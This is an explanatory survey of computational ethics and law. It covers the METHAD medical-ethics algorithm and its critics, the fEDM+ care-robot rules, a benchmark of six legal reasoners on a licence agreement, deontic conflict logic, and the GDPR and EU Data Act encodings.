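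The team also added variations of the cases, each with one parameter changed, to help the algorithm find out which factors mattered.

At first, METHAD tended to favour treating competent patients who had refused highly beneficial treatment. Its recommendations in these cases were 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answers. In most of the training cases, a large benefit with little risk went together with a recommendation to treat, and there were too few refusals for the algorithm to learn that autonomy can override this. The team responded by adding more variations in which autonomy was decisive.

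This repair reduced the error, but a rule would have been more direct. When explaining symbolic methods, Meier and colleagues give the example that doctors should follow a patient's preferences if she is an adult and fully capable. A developer could apply this rule before METHAD calculates anything and use the graph only for patients whose capacity is impaired or who ask for a doubtful treatment. The most settled norm in the field would then no longer depend on how many examples of it the casebooks contained.

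### Agreement with ethicists

Meier and colleagues used two thirds of the dataset's 69 cases for training and one third for testing, and repeated the split three times with different cases in each part. They trained ten models for each split and averaged the results, because genetic algorithms involve chance. They counted a recommendation of 0.5 or more as approval of the treatment.

METHAD agreed with the textbook solutions and the team's ethicists in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. On average, its recommendations were 0.11 away from the experts' answers in training and 0.23 away in testing. Hein, Meier and colleagues (2022), in *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics*, the technical companion paper, describe the fit as fairly good. Agreement varied widely between types of cases:

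| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

This is better evidence than the single verdict for ApplE's opioid case, because METHAD had not seen the test cases and many of the answers came from outside the team. But each test used only 23 cases (a third of 69), so 75% agreement means about six wrong answers. The algorithm had to set 54 connections from only about 46 original cases, which makes it easy to fit chance patterns in the training data and may explain much of the drop from 92% to 75%. The mental health result is based on three cases, so it provides almost no evidence.

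The overall figure would also be easier to interpret alongside a simple baseline. If two thirds of the experts' answers favoured treatment, a program that approved every treatment would reach 67% without using any ethical principle. The high score for refusals may partly reflect the variations the team added after noticing the problem.

### Objections and replies

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published commentaries on METHAD, and the developers answered some of them in *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* (2022). They sorted the criticisms into those about how they had built METHAD and those about whether anyone should use such a system.

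The bluntest criticism of the second kind came from Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou (2022), in *AIgorithmic Ethics: A Technically Sweet Solution to a Non-Problem*. A "technically sweet" project appeals to its makers because it is interesting to build. Sauerbrei and colleagues complain that the team never explained why an AI tool is the right way to help with ethical decisions, and they wonder what good it could do.

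Meier (2026) points out in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* that ethics committees' work is labour-intensive and their answers can be slow. In the original paper, the developers propose METHAD for teaching, for informal advice on cases too minor for a committee, and perhaps eventually for emergencies with more decisions than people can handle. The emergency use is the least convincing, because somebody would have to enter up to 20 parameters for each patient during the emergency. The case for informal advice depends on how often clinicians want an ethicist's opinion and cannot get one in time, which a survey of hospitals could establish.

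In *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, Coin and Dubljević (2022) object to the choice of principlism and to how METHAD implements it. Two of METHAD's three principles concern good and bad outcomes, so they think it gives too much weight to consequences and too little to duties and character. Many inputs are also subjective, so two nurses could enter different numbers for the same patient. Finally, the output has no neutral point, which favours intervention. In the formula above, if the influences on the recommendation cancel out exactly, the result is f(0) = 0.5, which METHAD counts as approval.

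Coin and Dubljević prefer their own Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which rates the person acting, the act and its results separately on a scale from −2 to +2, with 0 for missing information. Having a value for missing information is an improvement, and METHAD could do something similar by reporting scores near 0.5 as undecided. But Coin and Dubljević would at first let machines decide only when all three ratings agree. Clinicians rarely need advice in such cases, and when the ratings disagree, the model has the same problem of weights as METHAD.

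Meier and colleagues acknowledge that principlism is a limitation and that other approaches suit some problems better. They say an algorithm combining several approaches is not yet feasible, and that hospitals should use METHAD only where they would also accept guidance from the principles. The restriction is reasonable, though a hospital may not know in advance which cases it covers.

In *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) make a different criticism, about the answers METHAD learned from. They compare METHAD with software that detects lung cancer, which can outperform radiologists because its training data include early scans in which the radiologists missed a cancer that later tests confirmed. Ethics has no such later test, so a program that learns only from committees' verdicts can at best match the committees, including their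 mistakes. Meier and colleagues concede that committee decisions are not objectively right, and say they aim to reproduce the advice committees typically give.

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues add that the training cases were rather obvious, so the weights may not carry over to hard ones. For example, it is fairly clear that an unconscious adult should have painful surgery that will very probably save his life, but much less clear whether a child should endure three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life. They suggest training a system on many ordinary people's judgments about simple cases, though this would not give a correct answer for the child's case either.

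They are more hopeful about transparency. If METHAD gives beneficence less weight than a committee does, the committee can see where it differs and explain why. Committee members often have strong intuitions without knowing exactly what produced them, so METHAD could be useful even when they reject its advice. It could also show that one set of priorities favours continuing treatment and another favours stopping. That would help people understand their disagreement, although no algorithm can settle it.

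### fEDM+ and several standards at once

Dyoub and Lisi (2026) build something close to this last idea in *fEDM+*. They had earlier worked on answer set programming for ethical rules and now use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. For example, a condition with a severity score of 7 out of 10 might be "medium" to a degree of 0.4 and "high" to a degree of 0.6. Their system extends a framework called fEDM. It first estimates the ethical risk and then chooses an action.

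Their example is the dilemma MedEthEx addressed, with a care robot whose competent patient refuses her medicine. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again now. Each rule has a certainty factor between 0 and 1 and a list of the principles behind it:

```
severity(high) ∧ mental(bad)  →  risk(high)       0.9  {nonmaleficence, beneficence}
risk(high)                    →  try again now    0.9  {beneficence, nonmaleficence}
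risk(medium)                  →  try again later  0.7  {beneficence, autonomy}
risk(low)                     →  accept           0.8  {autonomy}
```

To explain a decision, the system adds up, for each principle p, the strength μ of every rule r that supported the action a and lists that principle, multiplied by the rule's certainty factor CF:

```
Score(p, a) = Σ μ_r · CF_r
```

If the rule for high risk fires at a strength of 0.8, it adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to both beneficence and nonmaleficence. The robot can then report which principles weighed most in its decision. However, the labels do not affect the decision. If a developer replaced "autonomy" with "beneficence" in the last rule, the robot would act as before but give a different reason. In METHAD, activation passes through the principles before reaching the recommendation, so changing the principles can change the advice.

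Dyoub and Lisi also replace the single set of correct answers with three "referents", which represent what a patient advocate, a clinician and a hospital ethics board would expect. The advocate puts autonomy first, the clinician nonmaleficence and the board beneficence. Each referent has its own tolerance for risk and for deviations from the action it expects. The system passes if, in every case, it comes close enough to at least one referent in both its action and its ranking of principles.

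The first version of the robot failed. It ignored the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, which all three referents included, and it lacked nine of the rules they expected. With these added, the robot estimated the risk in a test case at 63.1% and chose to try again now. The advocate and the board expected it to try again later. The clinician expected the same action as the robot, but the similarity score was 0.81, below the clinician's threshold of 0.85. The researchers then proposed raising some certainty factors to bring the results closer to the referents.

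These checks found an omission, and they show who disagrees with the robot and why. But adjusting the numbers until the referents agree uses the test cases for training, so only new cases could show whether the revised robot is better. The test also gets easier to pass with each added referent, because the robot has to agree with only one. In the test case, trying again now and trying again later each matched a referent's expected action, and an advocate with stricter views on autonomy might have expected the robot to accept the refusal.

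Adding a factor to METHAD takes only a node and a few links, but its developers estimate that more robust advice would require hundreds of new cases. Experts have to write the fEDM+ rules. These need no training cases, but Dyoub and Lisi warn that the number of rules may grow combinatorially. Two factors with three levels each have nine combinations, while six such factors have 729.

### Use in real consultations

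Neither system appears to have advised anyone in a real consultation. Meier considers 75% agreement good for a pilot study but too low for clinical use, and thinks people should make real ethical decisions themselves for now. Dyoub and Lisi have implemented the robot's decision model in Python, but leave comparing it with expert panels on realistic cases to future work.

Clinicians can already ask a chatbot for informal advice. Meier discusses a 2023 test in which ChatGPT advised on a woman in labour who refused a caesarean section. It failed to distinguish a refusal that endangers only the patient from one that also endangers her baby, so it had trouble with competent refusals, as METHAD did at first. Meier cautions that such findings may not apply to later models. A chatbot can justify its answer in words, but the justification may not reflect how it reached the answer. METHAD gives a definite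 number, and people can inspect its weights. Meier would like a tool that gives both a definite judgment and a verbal justification.

Even if METHAD agreed with ethicists more often, we would still not know how it affects its users' decisions. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a randomised trial of software that listened to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The software recognised more cases than the dispatchers, and faster, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cases than those who worked without them.

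## One licence agreement encoded for six reasoners

An encoded norm can help with a decision only if a program can apply it in a reasonable time, even when other norms override it. Robaldo, Batsakis and colleagues (2023), in *Compliance checking on first-order knowledge with conflicting and compensatory norms*, tested this by writing one licence agreement in six rule formats and timing programs on growing amounts of data as they checked compliance, that is, whether what people did conforms to a set of norms. Like hospital rules, the agreement contains a ban with exceptions, two norms that clash and a duty to repair a breach, though its subject is far from medical ethics.

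### The licence and its eight norms

Under the agreement, a licensor lets a licensee evaluate a product. The text has four short articles, which Robaldo and colleagues turned into eight norms:

| Norm | Content | Effect on other norms |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | The licensee must not evaluate the product. | |
| 1b | With a licence, the licensee may evaluate it. | Overrides 1a |
| 2a | The licensee must not publish the results. | |
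| 2b | With the licensor's approval, the licensee may publish them. | Overrides 2a |
| 2c | A licensee who publishes without approval must remove the results. | Compensates for breaking 2a |
| 3a | The licensee must not publish comments on the evaluation. | |
| 3b | A licensee who may publish the results may also publish comments. | Overrides 3a |
| 4a | A licensee commissioned to do an independent evaluation must publish the results. | Overrides 2a |

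Norm 2a is defeasible because 2b and 4a override it. Norm 2c is compensatory because it repairs a breach of 2a. Norm 3b depends on another norm, since we must work out whether the results are allowed before we can tell whether comments are. *Compliance checking in reified I/O logic via SHACL* (Robaldo and Adebayo, 2021) gives an everyday example in which a manager's secretary is obliged to note a meeting in the diary if the manager is obliged to attend it.

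Some of this comes from the researchers, not the licence. Article 1 only grants a licence, so the general ban in norm 1a is an inference about what would hold without one. The priority of norm 4a over norm 2a is a bigger addition. Article 4 obliges a commissioned evaluator to publish, Article 2 forbids publishing without approval, and nothing in the text ranks the two articles. Robaldo and colleagues acknowledge that they added this priority and that a critic could say the licence leaves a gap.

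The addition takes only one line, but it may change the program's verdict. Suppose a commissioned evaluator discovers that a heater can catch fire, and the manufacturer refuses to approve publication. The added priority requires her to publish, whereas the opposite priority would require her to keep quiet. A user who saw only the verdict would not know that a programmer had made this choice.

The researchers also simplified the licence by leaving out time. An earlier version gave the licensee 24 hours to remove the results, but in this version every norm applies to the situation "now".

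### One breach, step by step

Suppose Lena has a licence, evaluates the heater and posts her results online. In answer set programming (ASP), with the names and conditions simplified, the rules that matter are:

```
prohibited(P)  ←  publishes(P, X, R), resultOf(R, E), happened(E),
                  not approved(P), not commissioned(P)

obligatory(removal(P, X, R))  ←  prohibited(P), happened(P),
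                                 publishes(P, X, R), resultOf(R, E)

violation(A)  ←  prohibited(A), happened(A), not compensated(A)
violation(A)  ←  obligatory(A), not happened(A), not compensated(A)
```

The condition "happened" separates acts that took place from acts that the data merely describe. A norm can forbid a posting that nobody makes, so the program must be able to represent the posting without implying that it occurred.

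1. Lena's posting, pub-1, contains the results of an evaluation that happened. The program finds no approval and no commission, so it derives that pub-1 is prohibited.
2. Because pub-1 happened anyway, the program derives a duty for Lena to remove the results. Nobody has recorded a removal yet, so the program creates a name for the required act, removal(pub-1, lena, results).
3. If Lena does nothing, the program reports two violations: the posting and the missing removal.
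4. If she takes the results down, the program looks for an act of removal by the same person concerning the same results. It finds hers and treats the duty as fulfilled and the posting as compensated, so it reports no violation.

If the licensor had approved the posting, the program would also report no violation, but in that case the exception would have blocked the prohibition at step 1 and Lena would have had nothing to repair.

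Step 4 matches removals to postings too loosely. It checks who removed the results and which results they were, but not which posting the removal concerned. If Lena posts the results on two websites and takes them off one, the program counts both postings as repaired. Because the program ignores time, it would also accept a removal from last month as the repair for a posting made today. Restoring the 24-hour deadline and linking each removal to a particular posting would fix this.

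The published ASP rules also have an odd consequence for commissioned evaluators. Norm 4a labels their posting "obligatory", but norm 3b allows comments only when the posting of results has the label "permitted", and none of the printed rules derives "permitted" from "obligatory". A commissioned evaluator without the licensor's approval must therefore publish her results but may not comment on them. Standard deontic logic avoids this with its axiom that whatever is obligatory is permitted. One extra rule would do the same here:

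```
permitted(A)  ←  obligatory(A)
```

### Facts in the ontology, norms in the rules

All six versions share a small OWL ontology. It has classes for actors, actions and objects, and relations that link an action to the person who performs it and the thing it concerns. One axiom requires every approval to come from exactly one licensor and to concern exactly one publication. The ontology also has classes for obligatory, permitted and prohibited actions, for violations, and for actions that took place.

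Robaldo and colleagues put only what holds without exceptions into the OWL ontology and wrote the norms separately in each format, because OWL cannot withdraw a conclusion when an exception turns up. Every format except SPINdle uses the same terms as the ontology. This makes the comparison fairer, because no team could speed up its program by inventing a shorthand such as "publishResultsOfEvaluationByLicensee".

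The formats differ mainly in how one norm overrides another:

| Format | How an exception blocks a ban |
|---|---|
| SHACL | An earlier rule marks the action as an exception, and the ban skips marked actions |
| ASP | The ban applies only if the program cannot derive the exception |
| DLV | The author groups rules under labels and ranks the labels |
| PROLEG | A separate statement makes one conclusion an exception to another |
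| Arg2P | The author ranks named rules, and the program builds a graph of arguments for and against each conclusion |
| SPINdle | The author ranks named rules |

The SHACL version uses a proposed extension that lets SHACL derive new facts as well as check data. Its rules can add facts but cannot delete them, so their order matters, unlike in ASP. If the ban on publishing ran before the rule about approval, an approved posting would get the label "prohibited" and keep it. The rule that allows comments has to run after the rule that permits publishing results and before the ban on comments. Someone has to work out this order by hand, which is manageable for eight norms but much harder for hundreds.

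SHACL and ASP also need a special class for each exception, and this licence already requires four. A ranking such as "Art2b > Art2a" is easier to read. PROLEG's developers first used conditions with "not", as ASP does, but replaced them after feedback from lawyers and law students who worked with the program. Robaldo and colleagues had the same experience while encoding the licence. Readability matters because the people best able to notice a wrong norm, such as lawyers or clinical ethicists, usually are not programmers.

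PROLEG explains a verdict as an imaginary dispute. A plaintiff uses the rules and the known facts to prove an allegation, such as that Lena published her results without permission, and a defendant answers with exceptions, such as the licensor's approval. Arg2P can represent more, including which courts or other authorities support each argument. This detail is unnecessary for the licence, because its priorities are fixed in advance, but it would be more useful in a trial, where the parties argue about which norm should prevail.

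Arg2P and SPINdle represent obligation with a logical operator, like the O of standard deontic logic, instead of a class of actions, which makes checking clumsier. Arg2P needs four rules to detect violations of this licence, one for each action that a norm may forbid or require, whereas ASP needs only the two shown above. The operator also applies to only one simple statement at a time. If it covered a description such as "Lena is a licensee and Lena publishes the results", standard deontic logic would apply the obligation to both parts, so Lena would have a duty to be a licensee.

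### How grounding multiplies rules

A rule with variables covers every licensee and every posting. Many reasoners cannot work with such a rule directly, so they first replace it with copies that have specific names in place of the variables, a step called grounding.

The ban on publishing has four variables: the posting P, the person X, the results R and the evaluation E. Suppose the data describe three licensees, each with one evaluation, one set of results and one posting, which makes 12 individuals. If the program tries every individual for every variable, it produces 12⁴ = 20,736 copies of the rule, of which only three match what happened. Doubling the data to six licensees and 24 individuals multiplies the copies by 16, to 24⁴ = 331,776, of which six match.

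Programs for ASP avoid most of this work by generating only copies that could affect the result. For example, a program that fills each variable only with things of the right type needs 3⁴ = 81 copies for three licensees. A program that follows the recorded links from each posting to its author, results and evaluation can reduce this to three.

SPINdle does not accept variables, so another program has to ground the rules first. In this test, the program that generated the data also wrote a complete set of SPINdle rules for each case. Each set has 18 rules, including those that detect violations, and seven rankings, so 200 cases require 3,600 rules and 1,400 rankings. Robaldo and colleagues included SPINdle because it is well known in research on legal reasoning, but they consider external grounding unfeasible for large amounts of data.

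### The data and the running times

The researchers had no large collection of real licence cases, so they generated artificial ones. Each case, or "state of affairs", contains a licensee, a licensor, a product and the actions that the norms mention. The generator decided at random whether each action took place, with a probability of 50% in the larger experiments. One licensee might therefore publish results with approval, while another publishes them without approval and then removes them.

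They ran everything on an ordinary computer with a 1.8 GHz processor and 16 GB of memory. Two programs, Clingo and DLV2, ran the ASP version, so there are seven sets of times for the six formats. The times for the smallest datasets, in seconds, were:

| Program | 10 cases | 30 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clingo (ASP) | 0.019 | 0.025 | 0.051 |
| DLV2 (ASP) | 0.055 | 0.034 | 0.055 |
| DLV | 0.035 | 0.051 | 0.097 |
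| SHACL | 0.091 | 0.122 | 0.148 |
| SPINdle | 0.063 | 0.099 | 0.187 |
| PROLEG | 0.398 | 0.631 | 1.374 |
| Arg2P | 398 | 1,040 | 1,927 |

Differences of a few hundredths of a second mean little here, and DLV2 took longer for 10 cases than for 30. But Arg2P took 32 minutes for 50 cases, about 35,000 times as long as DLV2. Robaldo and colleagues had expected the graph of arguments to slow it down, but not by so much, and they left Arg2P out of the remaining experiments.

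Arg2P's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of cases, at 35 to 40 seconds each. Robaldo and colleagues have in mind financial firms that must check millions of transactions a day against rules on fraud, money laundering and tax. At Arg2P's rate, checking one million transactions would take more than a year.

The next experiment went up to 200 cases. The three ASP-based programs (Clingo, DLV2 and DLV) were faster than the others, and DLV2 was the fastest. PROLEG was so much slower that its times had to be shown in a separate chart.

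The researchers then increased the number of norms by copying the licence up to 200 times and renaming the terms in each copy. This produced up to 1,600 norms, more than the roughly 1,000 rules in DAPRECO, a machine-readable version of European data law. PROLEG and SPINdle took more than 15 seconds on the largest set. DLV2 lost its lead and was slower than Clingo, DLV and even SHACL. Robaldo and colleagues explain that DLV2 is better at grounding, which takes most of the computation when there are many facts, while Clingo is better at the subsequent solving, which gets harder when there are many rules. They therefore recommend DLV2 for large amounts of data and Clingo for large sets of norms.

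This experiment does not fully separate the effect of rules from the effect of data. The paper describes the number of cases as fixed at ten, but the generator created ten new cases for each copy of the licence, so 200 copies came with 2,000 cases. SPINdle, which needs a separate set of rules for each case, had to process about 36,000 rules, ten times as many as in the earlier experiment with 200 cases. That may be why it kept up with the faster programs in that experiment but not in this one.

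The final experiment kept all 200 copies and raised the number of cases for each copy from 10 to 200. The researchers left out PROLEG and SPINdle, which were already too slow. SHACL took more than 24 seconds at 100 cases per copy, and the paper gives no times for it beyond that. DLV2 was again faster than Clingo and DLV. The paper reports no crashes, so "failure" in these experiments means a program was too slow to be worth continuing.

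Copies of one licence are also easier for a reasoner to handle than real law, because no norm in one copy can override or depend on a norm in another. In a hospital, a single definition of "emergency" may affect rules about consent, staffing and privacy, and a change to one rule may create a conflict with several others. Robaldo and colleagues accept that the copies add no variety and leave tests on larger and more varied sets of norms to future work.

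The times also exclude some preparation. A hospital that kept its records in RDF could run the SHACL rules on them directly, but it would have to convert the records before Clingo could use them. For an organisation whose data change every minute, repeated conversion could cancel out much of ASP's speed advantage. The time for SPINdle also excludes grounding.

These experiments measured only speed. Every format received the same cases, so anyone can compare the verdicts to find a slip in one of the encodings. This would not reveal a mistake that all the encodings share, such as a wrong reading of Article 4. No lawyer judged the cases independently, so the experiments provide no evidence that the verdicts agree with a lawyer's.

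### Speed, explanation and expressive power

Of the programs tested, only PROLEG and Arg2P explain their conclusions, and they were also the slowest. An ASP program returns a set of facts that satisfies all the rules together, without a record of which rules produced which facts. It is particularly difficult to explain why something is absent from the set, for example why an approval is not listed as valid. Researchers have built tools that reconstruct the reasoning, but these add another layer to the program. SHACL should be easier to trace because its rules run in a known order.

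One possible solution is for lawyers to write and check the norms in PROLEG, and for a translator to turn them into ASP for processing large datasets. The two formats are mathematically equivalent, according to earlier work that Robaldo and colleagues cite. The translation might lose the explanations, but an organisation could check all its cases in ASP and run PROLEG only on those where someone asks for a reason.

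For decision support, the slower programs may be fast enough. PROLEG checked 50 cases in 1.4 seconds, and a hospital clerk who wants to send a patient's record needs an answer about only one. An explanation is probably more useful to her than an answer a fraction of a second sooner. Arg2P's delay would be harder for her to accept, but it would matter little to an ethics committee that meets once a week.

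Other researchers have tried to limit the computation needed for reasoning by writing norms entirely in OWL. According to Robaldo and Adebayo, the usual method is to define a class of all the things that comply with a norm, such as disclosures with consent. Bonatti and colleagues (2020) used this method to check policies against European data law. Robaldo and Pozzato report that Bonatti and colleagues chose OWL to limit computation and acknowledged that their framework could not represent norms that stronger norms override.

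Francesconi and Governatori found a partial solution. They give each exception its own subclass, disjoint from the things the general norm applies to. In the licence, approved postings would form one subclass, and the ban would cover only the rest. Their example has six norms. Four override another norm, but none compensates for a breach or depends on another permission. Robaldo and colleagues say it is unclear how OWL could represent those last two kinds of norm, and note that Francesconi and Governatori suggest using SHACL in future.

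Some norms also need arithmetic over several records, which OWL does not support. Suppose a hospital allows no more than 30 opioid tablets per patient per month. A doctor could write a patient three prescriptions for 15 tablets each in one month, and each would be within the limit by itself. The program has to add up the patient's prescriptions for that month. Anim, Robaldo and Wyner (2024), whose work Robaldo and Pozzato summarise, showed that the simpler type of SHACL rule cannot express such norms either, and proposed SHACL rules that contain SPARQL queries.

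The extra power has a price beyond longer running times, because a program with such rules may never stop. Robaldo and Pozzato explain that OWL axioms add no new resources to an RDF graph. If the graph has a set R of resources, of which a subset P are relations, then the number of possible triples is at most:

```
|R| × |P| × |R|
```

A graph with 1,000 resources, including 20 relations, can therefore contain at most 20 million triples, and a reasoner that keeps adding them must eventually finish. A SPARQL rule can create new individuals, so this limit doesn't apply. In their example, a rule gives every man a wife. Each time the program repeats the rule, it creates another wife for every man, so it never finishes.

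The duty to remove results could cause the same problem, since the SHACL version creates a new individual for each required removal. A program that repeated the rule until nothing changed would give Lena an endless list of identical duties. A condition that stops the rule if a suitable individual already exists prevents this. ASP programs can also run forever. Once their rules can build new names, such as removal(pub-1, lena, results), no general method can guarantee that every program will finish. The licence avoids this problem because its chain of duties is short and never leads back to itself.

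### Conflicts that no priority resolves

All six versions of the licence depend on somebody being able to rank the norms. If the researchers had not added the priority for commissioned evaluators, and the manufacturer of the heater still refused approval, the evaluator would be both required to publish her results and forbidden to publish them.

Without the priority, the ASP rules would derive that her posting is both obligatory and prohibited. The program would still be consistent, because the two labels are different classes. But if she published the results and then removed them, the checker would count her duty to publish as fulfilled and her breach of the ban as compensated. It would report full compliance even though nobody could read about the fire risk any more.

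Robaldo and Pozzato prefer the program to report the conflict. Their ontology follows the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, who held that two norms conflict when complying with one means violating the other. They leave out priorities because they are interested in conflicts where neither norm is stronger, as in their example of the fire and the sandstorm.

Removing the axiom of standard deontic logic that rules out such a pair of duties is not enough, because the remaining axioms still produce an absurd result:

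```
O(leave) ∧ O(¬leave)  →  O(leave ∧ ¬leave)  →  O(q)   for any q
```

The first step combines the two duties into one. The second uses the principle that whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. Since every statement follows from a contradiction, the people in the building would have a duty to do anything at all, including starting another fire, a result logicians call deontic explosion.

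A logic for conflicts has to prevent the explosion without losing useful inferences. In the standard test, Smith ought to serve in the army or do alternative national service, but he ought not to serve in the army. It seems to follow that he ought to do the alternative service. Some logics that block the explosion also block this conclusion. Robaldo and Pozzato keep it by giving up the principle that "A" implies "A or B" for any B. They also have a practical reason to drop this principle, because a program that applied it to a knowledge graph would add pointless alternatives endlessly.

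Their program stores a conflict as a link between the two norms, so that software can find and report it. It also covers clashes between a prohibition and a permission, which most earlier logics of conflict leave out, and partial clashes, such as one between a duty to pay in cash and a duty to pay by card. To recognise these, the program has to compare the details of actions. For example, any payment with the right payer and amount fulfils a duty to pay £3, whatever the method. If the record doesn't state the amount, the program cannot conclude that the payer has complied.

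The program also cannot conclude that he has broken the rule. RDF treats a missing payment as unknown, so to prove a violation the program would have to rule out every way he might have paid. Robaldo and Pozzato point out that many laws solve this by requiring people to provide evidence of compliance. A program can then treat missing evidence as a breach, as the SHACL check did when it found no consent on file for disclosure-17. This is a legal decision about who bears the burden of proof, and a programmer should not make it based only on whether a language treats data as complete.

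Sometimes the facts make a norm impossible to follow, as with the ban on cash and the cash-only parking meter. The program then records that anyone who pays there necessarily violates the ban. An authority could use this record to avoid punishing drivers who had no alternative. In a hospital, a similar record might show that a ward could not meet its staffing rule because nobody with the required qualification was available.

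Reporting a conflict is most useful to people who have time to change the norms. Robaldo and Pozzato write mainly for legislators, who could amend a law before anyone faces the conflict. The manufacturer and the evaluator could likewise renegotiate their licence. A flood coordinator or a nurse has to act at once, and the program will tell them only that every available option breaks a rule. Reporting this is still more honest than giving a verdict based on a priority that nobody agreed to, but the user also needs to know whom to call.

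The ontology is not ready for such uses. Its rules apply norms to particular people, so finding a conflict between two general norms requires running them on invented people who meet the conditions of both. It cannot yet detect that a duty to pay at least £10 conflicts with a ban on paying more than £5. It also has no way to represent time, which Robaldo and Pozzato consider necessary for use with real legislation. Without dates, a program could report a conflict between an old law and the amendment that replaced it.

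## European data law written as machine-readable rules

The licence agreement contained only eight norms. A whole statute contains hundreds, which people have to write, check, and then revise whenever a legislature amends the law or a court interprets it. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, report anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder can encode only four or five pages a day, with a serious risk of burnout, and say that a recent experiment confirmed this rate. For large bodies of law, this labour may be more limiting than the speed of the reasoners.

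### DAPRECO and the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. *The DAPRECO knowledge base* (Robaldo, Bartolini and Lenzini, 2020) represents it in 966 formulas, of which 271 are obligations, 76 permissions and 619 constitutive rules.

DAPRECO's formulas build on PrOnto, an OWL ontology of privacy concepts. PrOnto has an attribute for whether the processing of personal data is lawful, but does not specify what makes it lawful. DAPRECO's constitutive rules supply these conditions. Its logic represents each norm as a pair (x, y) in one of three sets. In set C, for constitutive rules, x counts as y. In set O, y is obligatory given x, and in set P, y is permitted given x. A program first applies the rules in C to the recorded facts, for example to determine whether processing is lawful. It then applies the rules in O and P to the results.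 The rules in O include the duty to process data lawfully.

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a person's consent can make processing lawful. Article 8 makes an exception for online services offered to children under 16, who also need a parent's consent or authorisation. Member states may lower the age limit, but not below 13. In simplified form, the rules for the child's own consent are:

```
lawful(P)          ←  subject(W, P), consents(W, P), not childException(P)
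childException(P)  ←  subject(W, P), age(W) < minAge(P)
minAge(P) = 16     ←  not nationalException(P)
minAge(P) = 14     ←  controllerIn(P, France)
```

The last rule represents an invented French law that sets the age limit at 14. As printed, it does not switch off the default of 16, so both limits would apply to a French company and a 15-year-old's consent would still not count. The maintainer also needs a rule that makes France a national exception, so this change takes more than the one new line it seems to need.

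Robaldo wrote the formulas in about four months, roughly a dozen per working day, using an editing tool that links each one to a paragraph of the GDPR. He had helped invent the logic, so a newcomer would probably need longer.

In 2020, DAPRECO was the largest publicly available collection in LegalRuleML, an XML format for legal rules. Robaldo and colleagues attribute the lack of other large collections to the notation in earlier work, which nests formulas inside one another and is therefore hard to read and correct. Their own formulas are flat lists of simple statements. But notation is probably only part of the reason, because even in the flat notation the duty to report a data breach has ten conditions, and whoever writes them must understand both the law and the logic. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn et al., 2026) describes existing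 formal versions of the GDPR as written largely by hand and dependent on experts.

### Rival readings of one rule

DAPRECO also links the GDPR to security standards, so that a company can use compliance with a standard as evidence that it complies with the law. According to the project description on Cyberwatching.eu, finding these links without a shared knowledge base would soon become too much work for a single company or authority.

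One link in DAPRECO depends on whether every unauthorised access to personal data is a "data breach", which the GDPR requires a company to report. Robaldo and colleagues invent three court rulings on this question. An Italian court rules that every unauthorised access is a data breach. A Spanish court rules that it is one only if a breach of security caused the access. A French court follows the Italian rule but exempts security tests. If a company hires someone to test its defences by breaking in, its data processor would have to report the intrusion under the Italian ruling but not under the French one. DAPRECO stores all three readings and marks them as mutually exclusive. This preserves the disagreement, but every new ruling may add rules to maintain.

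Vague words in the law remain vague in the formulas. The GDPR requires some companies to take "reasonable steps" to tell others that a person wants data deleted, and DAPRECO represents the word "reasonable" as a condition with the same name. A person, such as a judge, still has to decide whether the steps were reasonable.

### DAOnt and the EU Data Act

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers access to data from connected products such as smartwatches and industrial robots. In *DAOnt*, Leyva-Sánchez, Linde and colleagues (2025) present what they call the first ontology for the Act. They annotated the Act to identify its main actors, concepts and relations, then wrote 12 competency questions. Nine are general, such as who holds the data, and three concern who has violated a particular provision. They also reused terms from existing vocabularies for legal concepts, usage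 policies and data privacy.

The ontology covers 18 of the Act's 50 articles and omits, among others, the rules on switching between cloud providers. The team wrote compliance queries for only three provisions.

Article 4(1) requires a data holder, such as a watch manufacturer, to make data accessible to the user "without undue delay". The data must be free of charge, machine-readable and of the same quality as the holder's own. In the main example, Charlie requests the health data from his smartwatch and the manufacturer sends nothing. With its prefixes removed, the query that detects this violation is:

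```
SELECT ?holder ?data WHERE {
  ?sharing   a B2CDataSharing ; governedBy ?contract .
  ?contract  hasRecipient ?user .
  ?user      a ConsumerUser ; ownsOrUses ?product ; requestsAccessTo ?data .
  ?holder    a DataHolder ; hasData ?data .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS {
    ?holder     performsLegalAction ?provision .
    ?provision  a DataProvision . }
}
```

The query finds a consumer who has a contract, owns or uses a product and has requested data. It then reports any holder of those data who has not performed an act of providing data. Each step from the article to the query involves a choice:

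| Article 4(1) | Condition in the query | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The user | A consumer named in a recorded contract | The query ignores a factory that requests its own robot's data |
| The data | Any data that the user requests and the holder has | The data need not come from the user's product |
| Make accessible | The holder has provided some data | It may have provided them to somebody else |
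| Without undue delay | None | A request made a minute ago already counts as a violation |
| Free, machine-readable, same quality | None | A screenshot that costs €50 would pass |

The third row shows the most serious problem. If the manufacturer has ever sent data to another customer, the query finds that act of providing data and does not report Charlie's case. The fault would not appear in a graph with only one customer per manufacturer, but a real manufacturer may have thousands. Linking each act to the data provided and its recipient would fix it.

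Leyva-Sánchez and colleagues intend for people or language models to judge whether a delay is "undue" and enter the answer in the graph. The query would then need another condition that checks this answer.

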